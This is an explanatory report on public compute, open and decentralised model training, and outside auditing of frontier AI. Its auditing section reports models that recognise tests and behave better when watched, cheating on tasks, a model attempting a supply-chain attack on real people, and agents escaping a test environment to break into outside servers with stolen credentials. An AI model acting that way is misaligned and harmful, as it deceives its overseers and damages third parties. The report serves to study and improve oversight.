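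Marin, a project led from Stanford University, trained its models on TPUs that Google lent it for free. Its researchers post each experiment and its purpose online before they run it, and anyone can watch the results come in. When its 32-billion-weight model became unstable during training, the team changed the network's design and continued from the existing weights. It later discovered that a batch of mathematical text contained questions from a standard test and that the program had not shuffled the data properly. The team repeated the last stage of training and published an account of both mistakes. Companies normally keep such failures private, so others might repeat them at their own expense.

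Ai2 compared the three with open-weight models of similar size. The scores are out of 100 and are for base models, meaning models before fine-tuning. The compute figures assume six FLOP per weight per token.

| Base model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Mathematics | Programming (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B, fully open | November 2025 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 62 | 67 |
| Marin 32B, fully open | October 2025 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 49 | 52 |
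| Apertus 70B, fully open | September 2025 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 40 | 33 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, open weights | September 2024 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 65 | 66 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, open weights | July 2024 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 62 | 57 |

Ai2 chose the tests and developed Olmo 3 with them in mind, so the comparison probably favours its own model. Apertus did about as well as Llama 3.1 70B on its own developers' tests of general knowledge and reasoning. Even so, its scores in mathematics and programming are strikingly low for a model that used six times as much compute as Olmo 3. Apertus's developers spread its training over many languages, while Ai2 put a great deal of work into mathematical text and code. A public developer's training choices can matter as much as the number of chips it has.

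As a finished chatbot, the best fully open model, Olmo 3, was well behind the frontier. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest for American school students, its reasoning version scored about 72 per cent, and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3 of the same size scored about 71. OpenAI had reported almost 95 per cent for GPT-5 three months earlier.

### What researchers can do with the training data

To find out where a model's behaviour came from, a researcher usually needs its training data as well as its weights.

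Ai2's OLMoTrace links a model's answer to documents in its training data. Within a few seconds, it searches trillions of tokens of training text for long runs of words that match the answer exactly. It keeps the least common runs, because everyday phrases appear in too many documents, and shows the documents that contain them. A match shows that the passage was in the training data, but not that this document caused the answer, since the model may have learned the same thing from many paraphrases.

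Researchers can also count how often something appears in the data. In 2022 Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues gave arithmetic problems to models from EleutherAI, which had published their training text. The models were much more accurate with numbers that appeared often in that text than with rare ones, in some cases by more than 70 percentage points. This suggests that they had partly memorised arithmetic instead of learning a general method. Someone with only the weights could not have connected the errors to the training data.

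The strongest evidence about what causes a model's behavior comes from repeating its training with one change. EleutherAI built its Pythia models for this purpose, training them all on the same text in the same order and saving many intermediate copies. In one experiment, its researchers took a copy from late in training and repeated the remaining training with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. The resulting models showed less gender bias on standard tests. Because everything else was the same, the change in pronouns must have caused the difference.

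Kyle O'Brien and colleagues used the same approach to study a safety question in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with material useful for making biological weapons removed. The filtered models did much worse on tests of that subject but as well as the others on unrelated tests. They were also resistant to fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens meant to restore the missing knowledge.

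Each of these models learned from about 550 billion tokens, so one training run took

6 × 6.9 × 10⁹ × 5.5 × 10¹¹ ≈ 2.3 × 10²² FLOP

or about 16,000 H100-hours at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A UK Innovator grant would pay for nine such runs. A researcher with four H100s would need more than five months for one.

### Does public computing have to keep up?

The argument against spending public money on AI chips is that governments will always be too late. Allen and Taufer report that the training compute of notable models has doubled about every five months. If that continues, training compute will grow 16-fold in the 20 months between the announcement of Britain's new supercomputer and its opening. The machine's total budget of £750 million (about $1 billion) is roughly 2 per cent of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026.

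This is a strong argument against trying to match OpenAI, but most research does not require doing so. Isambard-AI can supply nearly 48 million GPU-hours a year, and the whole Olmo 3 family, including experiments, required less than a fifth as many. Researchers can also study much larger models without training them, for example through the National Deep Inference Fabric, an NSF-supported service for examining the internal computations of large language models. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* says the service uses DeltaAI, a machine in Illinois. DeltaAI has 456 GH200s, according to ACCESS, the programme that allocates time on many US academic supercomputers.

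However, a result from a model with seven billion weights may not hold for one with a trillion, and a small model cannot do the long, complicated tasks that companies now give to agents. Academics can study larger open-weight models, but only what companies choose to release. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of NeurIPS papers on BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. They suggest reserving public computing for work that companies are likely to neglect, such as testing large models for risks or building models for rare languages and tropical diseases.

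Public programmes also tend to help universities that are already strong. Allen and Taufer report that between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive US universities used about three quarters of the computing time on shared national machines. Applying takes time and technical knowledge, and ELIXIR-UK notes that its call provided GPU-hours but no money. A small college may have nobody to write the proposal or adapt the code.

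Whether users get an alternative to the big companies' models may depend more on how public programmes divide their machines than on how many chips they have. Kimi K2.5, which came close to GPT-5, probably took about four million H100-hours for its final run and 17 to 40 million including experiments. Isambard-AI could supply that within a year if it did almost nothing else. The UK divides it among many projects, none of which can request more than 1.4 million hours through the routes above. This is a sensible way to support science, but it rules out training a large general-purpose model. The Swiss could build Apertus because their national centre gave one team six million hours. A government that wanted to build a model closer to the frontier would have to turn away hundreds of other researchers for a year, and would still need the staff and practice tasks that companies pay so much for.

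## Training one model across scattered computers

If a dozen universities could train one model together on the machines they already had, they would not need to use all of a national supercomputer for a year. The internet used to be far too slow for that. Since 2023, researchers have found ways to cut the traffic between sites by a factor of 100 or more, and small groups have used these methods to train models with up to 72 billion weights.

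### Why training usually happens in one building

When many chips train a model together, each group of chips usually holds a copy of the model and works on different text. At every step, each group calculates a correction for every weight. The groups average their corrections and apply the result, so the copies stay identical.

For a model with 10 billion weights, the corrections take up 20 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Sending them over a connection of one gigabit per second takes

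20 × 8 ÷ 1 = 160 seconds

In a data centre, a whole step takes a few seconds, and Ai2's larger Olmo 3 model averaged about 6.4 seconds. Sending that model's 32 billion corrections over the same connection would take 512 seconds at each step, so its main pretraining run would have lasted almost ten years instead of six weeks. DeepSeek's V3 would take 5,000 years to train this way at 60 megabits per second, a typical home upload speed, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

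Unreliable machines are another obstacle, because no group can start the next step until all have finished the last one. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) cite Meta's training of Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. A data-centre operator can replace a faulty chip and restart from a saved copy, but if volunteers left every few minutes, the run would spend most of its time restarting.

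### DiLoCo

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, a paper from Google DeepMind, reduced the traffic by letting the copies drift apart for a while. The method works in rounds:

1. Each of k sites copies the shared weights, w.
2. Each site trains its copy alone, on its own part of the text, for H steps. Site i ends with the weights wᵢ.
3. Each site sends only the total difference between the old weights and its new ones, and the system averages these differences.
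4. The system applies the average to the shared weights with momentum, which means that it also repeats part of the movement from earlier rounds.
5. The sites copy the new shared weights and begin again.

In symbols, with v for the accumulated movement,

Δ = (1/k) Σᵢ (w − wᵢ)

v ← μv + Δ

w ← w − η(Δ + μv)

Here μ sets how much of the earlier movement to keep, and η sets the size of the step. With μ at 0 and η at 1, the new shared weights are the average of the sites' weights, as in hobbyist model merging. Momentum gave much better results than plain averaging.

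The sites communicate once every H steps, which cuts traffic by a factor of H. If H is 500, communication for the 10-billion-weight model takes 160 seconds once every 500 steps, an average of about a third of a second per step.

Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo with eight sites. The resulting model had a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same amount of computing and data. Lower perplexity means the model predicts text better. DiLoCo worked about as well when each site had a different kind of text, so organisations might be able to train a model together without pooling their documents.

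But the models had at most 400 million weights, and later work found that training becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows. Epoch AI calculates from one such study that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the computing power. If the trend continued, 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing as one data centre to produce an equally good model.

### Sending less, and splitting the model

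Sites can also compress what they send. Covenant-72B, the largest model yet trained over the internet, used a method called SparseLoCo (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). The software divides the changes into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest in each. Each of these takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, for a total of 896 bits per block. Sending the whole block at 32 bits per number would take 131,072 bits, or 146 times as many. The site keeps what it did not send and adds most of it to the next round's changes, so small but persistent changes are eventually sent.

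DiLoCo and SparseLoCo require every site to hold the whole model, which rules out most home computers. Pluralis Research, a company that works on training over the internet, instead divides the model's layers among machines. One machine runs a passage of text through its layers and sends the result to a machine that holds the next ones. The corrections travel back the same way. Sending these results would normally overwhelm a home connection, so Pluralis designed the model to keep them in a form that compresses about a hundredfold.

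Larger models suit this arrangement better. Doubling the width of a network's layers doubles the data the machines send but quadruples the arithmetic they do, so they spend a smaller share of their time waiting. Pluralis has also divided long documents among machines. Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2026) report in *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* that this works for passages of over 100,000 tokens on connections of 300 megabits per second.

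Newer methods avoid averaging across all sites. In *SPICE* (November 2026), each site exchanges some of its weights with a few partners that change each round, so a slow connection delays only some sites. SPICE predicted text better than the other decentralised methods in its tests while sending less data, but nobody seems to have used it for a large public training run yet.

### The largest runs

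Prime Intellect, a start-up, trained INTELLECT-1 in 2024 on up to 14 servers at a time. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024) say in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* that the servers were on three continents and came from 30 providers. Nous Research followed with Consilience, and Covenant AI with Covenant-72B in March 2026. Only approved participants could help train INTELLECT-1 and Consilience, but anyone with suitable hardware could help train Covenant-72B.

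Lidin and colleagues compared the three with two models trained in data centres, Meta's Llama 2 and LLM360's K2 (unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2). The compute figures are calculated at six FLOP per weight per token. MMLU tests knowledge with four-choice questions, so random guessing would score about 25 per cent. HellaSwag tests everyday common sense.

| Model | Trained | Weights | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU (%) | HellaSwag (%) |
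|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Over the internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7 | 70.3 |
| Consilience, first run | Over the internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2 | 63.7 |
| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 | 80.6 |
| LLM360 K2 | In a data centre | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5 | 82.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | In a data centre | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6 | 84.3 |

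Covenant-72B is therefore about as good as a leading open-weight model of 2023. Scattering the work may still have made the model worse, because Covenant AI had access to better training text than Meta did in 2023, which could have hidden the loss. The chat version also scored much lower than K2's on school mathematics problems, at 64 per cent against 79.

In July 2026 Pluralis reported training Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights, on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. It used 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs, and machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The model's loss ended close to that of a centrally trained reference model, but the network processed only 63 per cent as many tokens as H100s in a data centre would have with the same computing power.

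Not every stage of these projects took place over the internet. Covenant AI pretrained Covenant-72B entirely over the internet but fine-tuned the chat version offline. For *INTELLECT-2* (2025), Prime Intellect started from Alibaba's existing QwQ-32B model and distributed the part of reinforcement learning in which the model generates attempts at problems. This part is much easier to distribute because a machine can generate useful attempts with weights that are a few steps old. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines took part, and generating attempts used four times as much computing as updating the weights. Prime Intellect returned to centralised training for INTELLECT-3, a larger project.

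Training over the internet can also require more than a home connection. Covenant-72B's participants trained for 20 minutes at a time, then exchanged changes for about 70 seconds. By SparseLoCo's arithmetic, each participant's changes still came to about 2 gigabytes. Downloading 19 other participants' changes in 70 seconds would take over four gigabits per second, although Lidin and colleagues give a limit of 500 megabits per second for each node. The limit may have applied to each chip, but either way, few homes have such connections.

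### Catching bad contributions

A participant in an open run might send random numbers to collect a reward, copy someone else's work or try to damage the model. Covenant AI used a system called Gauntlet to score contributions. A validator measures the model's loss on a small sample of text before and after applying a participant's changes. It also checks whether the changes help more with the text assigned to that participant than with other text. If they don't, the participant gets a negative score, because they probably copied the changes or trained on something else. The system also scales down unusually large changes so that no participant can dominate the average.

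On average, 24.4 participants submitted changes in each round, and the system used 16.9 of the submissions. Some of the others failed the checks, but Covenant AI also kept spare participants to replace any that dropped out.

INTELLECT-2 needed a different check because its contributors sent the model's written attempts at problems. Its TOPLOC system requires each machine to send a compact record of the network's internal activity while the text was being generated. A checker can run the finished text through the model and compare the resulting activity with that record, which is much faster than generating the text again.

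These methods are better at catching lazy participants than patient attackers. A test of average loss would probably miss a change that improves predictions on ordinary text but also teaches the model to misbehave when a rare phrase appears. The attacker who put a backdoor in XZ Utils had likewise made useful contributions for years beforehand.

### How far it can grow

Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶, about 1,000 times as many. If the compute used in frontier runs has continued to grow fivefold a year, the largest run in late 2026 would use nearly 10,000 times as much as Covenant-72B.

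Epoch AI found that the compute used in decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, these runs would catch up with the frontier in about five and a half years. Recent growth has been slower. Covenant-72B came some 15 months after INTELLECT-1 and used eight times as much compute, which is about fivefold a year and no faster than growth at the frontier. Pluralis-8B, four months later, was much smaller.

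Slow connections are probably not the main limit. Epoch AI calculates that stronger compression alone would have let INTELLECT-1's participants train a model eight times as large, which would call for 64 times as much compute. It is less optimistic about how many chips a network could attract, and uses two earlier projects as guides:

- **Folding@home**, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak. Over 100 days that would be about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 40 times Covenant-72B's total and close to GPT-4's.
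- **Bitcoin** miners own equipment worth about $30 billion. The same money would buy a one-gigawatt AI data centre, which could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

On this basis, Epoch AI thinks today's networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, but does not expect them to reach the frontier this decade. The upper figure depends on paying participants, as Bitcoin pays its miners, whereas Folding@home relied on volunteers. Covenant AI rewarded its participants through Bittensor, a blockchain with its own currency. But a network that gives its weights away has little to sell, so it would need some other income to pay for billions of dollars' worth of chips.

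Pluralis wants contributors to earn money from the model itself. Each machine holds only some of the layers, and *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a way to train and run a model so that no participant can extract the full weights. People would then have to use the model through the network, which could charge them. Many people would share control over such a model, but unlike with an open-weight model, none of them could download a copy.

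### Who would gain control

Contributors to these runs still need suitable hardware. Covenant AI expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, equivalent to about 20 H100s. Renting 20 H100s at $2 per hour each would cost nearly $29,000 a month. A university department could afford that for a while, but few individuals could. Pluralis let people take part with a gaming PC, though so far only in training a small model.

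Central teams also made the important decisions. Covenant AI chose the model's design and the training text, and changed the training settings when progress stalled. Pluralis ran the service that admitted machines and assigned layers to each one. People who join a training run contribute electricity and chip time, unlike Linux contributors, who supplied ideas and could see what their patches changed. Participants in a run could use the published software to start their own, but they would then need the data, the experiments and enough other participants.

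Large companies are using the same methods to link their own data centres, which *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes from community projects. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* explains that finding five gigawatts of electricity in one place is hard, even as the United States builds more power stations, and that spreading a run over several states makes it easier. Shilov's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (2026) reported in November that Google, Cisco and Marvell were working on networks to connect AI data centres in different regions. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI describes how a ten-gigawatt run could use a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects companies to build single sites of several gigawatts first.

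Google DeepMind has the most advanced published method for training one model across scattered computers. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, 2026) describes how each site works at its own pace and sends its changes to a central program, which does not wait for late or broken sites. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, some chip would fail every 26 seconds. The method kept 88 per cent of the computing time useful, compared with 58 per cent for ordinary training that can drop failed chips and continue. The paper also reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, on connections of two to five gigabits per second. The training was more than 20 times as fast as synchronising at every step.

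The method also let Google combine different generations of its chips in one run and use idle capacity. A company with millions of chips in many places has much more idle capacity than any network of volunteers, and it doesn't have to pay strangers or check whether they are honest.

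## What outsiders need in order to audit a model

Anyone can download an open-weight model such as Covenant-72B and examine it, but people who want to check Claude or ChatGPT have to ask Anthropic or OpenAI. The company decides what they may see, for how long, and often what they may publish. Testers who can only question a model also learn less than they used to, because new models often recognise when they are being tested.

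### What an audit examines

In an audit, someone qualified systematically checks whether an organisation's claims are accurate or whether it meets a standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for work by independent outsiders who see information that the company does not publish. By this definition, someone who runs a benchmark through an ordinary ChatGPT account is assessing the model but not auditing it.

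Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model could help someone break into a power company's network. The auditor could examine four kinds of material:

- **Outputs.** The auditor asks the model for help in many different ways and checks whether its answers work.
- **Weights and internal activity.** The auditor fine-tunes the model on a little hacking material to see whether it has skills that it normally doesn't show, or records the activity inside it as it answers.
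- **Training data and methods.** The auditor searches the training text for working attack code and checks what the developer filtered out.
- **The developer's practices.** The auditor finds out who approved the release, what the company's own tests had shown and whether staff followed the company's rules.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "outside-the-box access" for access to information about data, methods and practices. It also describes "grey-box access", which gives a limited view inside the model, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next token.

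### What black-box tests miss

A prompt of only 20 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, can take (10⁵)²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ forms, so testers have to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues report that black-box tests are unreliable for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) and backdoors (behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off).

Even a long run of good results leaves room for rare failures. If an auditor tries n random prompts and none causes a failure, the true failure rate p could still be as high as the value that satisfies

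(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or p ≈ 3/n

with 95 per cent confidence. After 10,000 prompts without a failure, the rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 failures a day for a service that answers a billion prompts. The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble real ones, and attackers look for prompts that nobody has tested.

A black-box tester often cannot tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it. The difference matters if someone steals the weights, because the thief would run the model without the filter. The choice of prompts also affects the result, and a developer who knows the prompts can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, since its stated reasons often differ from the computation that produced the answer.

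An auditor with grey-box access can measure rare behaviour directly. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a dangerous question once in 10,000 times. A black-box tester would have to ask the question about 30,000 times for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a "yes". If "yes" is a single token, an auditor who can see token probabilities can get this rate by asking once.

White-box access lets auditors search for failures faster. The calculation used to adjust the weights in training can also show how changing each part of a prompt would affect the chance of a harmful answer, so auditors can improve an attack step by step instead of guessing. White-box access also lets auditors test a model by fine-tuning it. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers undid most of a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on a small number of harmful examples.

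Google took the opposite view in 2021, when it lobbied the European Union over the draft AI Act. It argued that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. This is reasonable for source code, which reveals little about how a trained network behaves, but it is a poor argument for withholding the weights. Fine-tuning and guided attacks are also tests of behaviour, and an auditor with white-box access can still run every black-box test.

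### Three levels of access

Developers and evaluators have had no common way to describe how much access an evaluator has. In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues proposed three access levels in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Each level in this table includes everything in the level above it.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | A question it can settle | A question it cannot settle |
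|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, including versions without filters or training to refuse; the model's written reasoning; basic facts about its training | Does the model give working attack instructions when someone asks plainly and no filter is on? | Does it have skills that prompts fail to bring out? |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, token probabilities, the filters' responses and a description of the developer's own tests | Does a little extra training bring out hidden skills? | Does the model recognise tests without writing that it has? |
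| AL3 | Internal activity, gradients, a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | Does its internal activity change when a task looks like a test? | Is the developer using another model that no outsider has examined? |

Time matters as much as access. All three levels allow at least 20 business days, but outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In three weeks or less, evaluators can usually run the tests they already have but cannot design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. More information helps little if evaluators don't have time to read it. Even a full list of the training data would not make a backdoor easy to find by black-box testing.

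Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 now. They knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box tests on a closed model.

### Four levels of assurance

An access level describes what an evaluator can see of one model. Brundage and colleagues proposed a separate scale, with steps called AI Assurance Levels, for how far others can rely on an auditor's conclusion. This depends on what the auditor had to take on trust.

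| Level | Time and access | A question it can settle | A question it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks; black-box access and some internal documents | Do standard tests show the model reliably helping with new kinds of cyberattack? | Do staff do what the documents describe? |
| AAL-2 | Months; grey-box access, decision records and interviews | Did staff follow the release rules for this model, and can an outsider reproduce the company's test results? | Has the company hidden a training run? |
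| AAL-3 | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | Has the company carried out a large training run in secret? | Has someone compromised the monitoring system itself? |
| AAL-4 | Permanent; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Is the company keeping to an agreed limit on compute, even if it is trying to cheat? | Did someone tamper with the chips before delivery? |

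In January 2026 only AAL-1 was possible, although Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-year. They recommend AAL-2 for the companies closest to the frontier and AAL-1 for other frontier developers. They suggest that AAL-4, which borrows from arms control, might one day help the United States and China check each other's compliance with an agreement.

Their rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. A million dollars is 0.002 per cent of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026, but about 6 per cent of the computing cost of the whole Olmo 3 family. Requiring AAL-2 of every developer would therefore burden mainly the small ones.

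Auditors need to look beyond the model because an accurate assessment of it can still leave them wrong about the company. A developer may have a well-controlled public model and a riskier one that only its staff use. It may give the audited model a new tool or relax a filter a week after the audit, which can change what the system can do without changing the weights. A model that refuses a harmful request in conversation may still carry it out in small pieces when it works as part of an agent. Careful controls on the public API are little help if a thief can reach the company's stored weights.

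### Models that recognise a test

Black-box tests are useful only if a model behaves in a test as it would in ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests frontier models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends.

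Models don't always write down that they have recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, cites AISI's results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor, but mentioned this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent.

In the worst case, this could make a dangerous model look safe. Imagine a model that misbehaves in one real task out of ten but never when it suspects a test. An auditor who ran 100 tests would expect ten failures if the model suspected nothing. If it suspected 96 of the tests, only four would be informative, and the chance of seeing no failure at all would be

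0.9⁴ ≈ 66 per cent

Real models are less consistent than this, and researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI on an experiment that edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 as it worked. Removing thoughts about being in a test raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent, and inserting such thoughts lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent.

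*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in November 2026 that added one line telling Claude Fable 5.2 that its task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The model then cheated in 7 per cent of attempts, down from 34 per cent without the line. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57 per cent against 53). The work took only a couple of days and the published comparison covers a single artificial task, so it is weak evidence about the model's behaviour in general.

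OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose or a false one changed its score substantially, in opposite directions. The models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the purpose had the largest gaps between tests and real use.

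These results can be reconciled if models respond less to being tested than to what they think the test rewards. A model may behave better than usual if it suspects its honesty is being tested, and worse if it thinks the test rewards finishing the task by any means. An auditor therefore needs at least the model's written reasoning to learn what the model thought the test was about. To compare tests with real use, the auditor also needs records of real use, which only the developer has. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment among the company's main methods, but outsiders cannot do this monitoring without OpenAI's help.

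Bad behaviour in a test is still strong evidence. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to carry out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper therefore advises evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour just because the model wrote that the setting was a simulation. Good behaviour deserves more doubt, since a model that suspects a test may have a reason to behave well.

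### Apollo Research's case for white-box access

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators should assume every model recognises when it is being tested, and should look for the effects of this in the model's internals. Recordings of internal activity may show effects that do not appear in the model's written reasoning.

A simple way to look for test awareness is to give a model two sets of prompts, one that looks like tests and one that looks like ordinary use. At some layer of the network, researchers record the activity for every prompt as a list of numbers. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, d. For a new prompt with activity h, the sum

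h · d

is larger when the activity looks more like the activity the model shows in tests. Researchers can also weaken the signal while the model is running, by replacing h with

h′ = h − αd

where α sets the strength of the change. They then see whether the model behaves differently when it no longer seems to recognise a test.

Anthropic used more elaborate methods of this kind on Mythos Preview, an earlier model. It found signs of test awareness that the model had not written down in 6.5 per cent of cases, and signs in the written reasoning in 0.8 per cent. When Anthropic suppressed the signal in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have access to the model's raw reasoning, internal activity and fine-tuning, and to versions with fewer safeguards. If a developer's own testers can suppress test awareness, outsiders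 should be able to do it too.

Apollo Research evaluates models for the leading labs and would benefit from better access, but its main argument does not depend on trusting Apollo. The figures for Mythos Preview come from Anthropic, and outsiders with black-box access could not have produced them and cannot check them. A signal that researchers label "test awareness" might partly reflect something else, such as an unusual writing style in test prompts, and researchers would be more likely to notice this if more of them worked on the same model.

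Relying on the developer also means accepting its choice of what to report. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found that in 43 per cent of the transcripts from its automated behavioural tests, internal signs of test awareness were connected to something the model chose to do. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36 per cent. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Readers need that estimate to judge how far to trust Anthropic's other results.

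### Who tests closed models, and on what terms

Most outside evaluators have the same access as any customer, according to Brundage and colleagues, who surveyed the field in December 2025. A few organisations get early or deeper access, including AISI, its American counterpart, Apollo Research and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models, in one of the first audits to reach AAL-1.

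All of this was voluntary. Evaluators worked under confidential contracts, and developers could influence when evaluators ran their tests, what they examined and what they published. Some evaluators depended on the developers for money as well as access. Developers often updated a model after the test without letting the evaluator test it again, and some did not name the evaluators they had used.

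A developer can therefore withhold the weights, the training data, the results of its own tests and the existence of models that only its staff use. Evaluators sometimes have to accept a developer's statement in place of evidence. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI once assured METR that the company's internal results did not contradict METR's findings, but METR could not confirm this without seeing the results.

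People without special access depend on what companies publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about building their models and how people use them. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. Some of the change comes from the method, because in 2024 the researchers began asking companies for reports, which included facts that had not been public, and in 2025 they changed many of the questions and added companies. Scores in 2025 ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM, so a company can disclose far more than most do. Developers were especially secretive about their training data and compute.

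Preparing for outside review can lead a developer to find mistakes in its own checks. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems, and disclosed three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

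### The OpenAI dismissals

Auditors also need to talk to a company's staff, who know things that the documents leave out. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how risky such contact can be for employees.

In July, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 9 October, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts.

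OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not describe what the researchers had done.

Korbak reported being told that the dismissal was over how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni was working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety before the company's near-term interests. The three researchers feared that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety, and they urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors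 in.

Neither side has published enough for an outsider to tell which is right, and both accounts may be partly true. The researchers could have broken a confidentiality rule while doing work they thought was their duty. But staff who don't know which conversations with an evaluator might cost them their jobs will probably say less. AAL-2 requires interviews across a company and a channel for whistleblowers, so auditors at that level would be among the first affected. Brundage and colleagues recommend written agreements that specify what auditors may examine and how they may use it. These agreements could also list what employees may tell auditors.

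### What open weights add

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can study it without a contract and publish the results without asking the developer. The developer cannot watch the tests. It also cannot change the downloaded copy, so another researcher can repeat the work years later on the same model.

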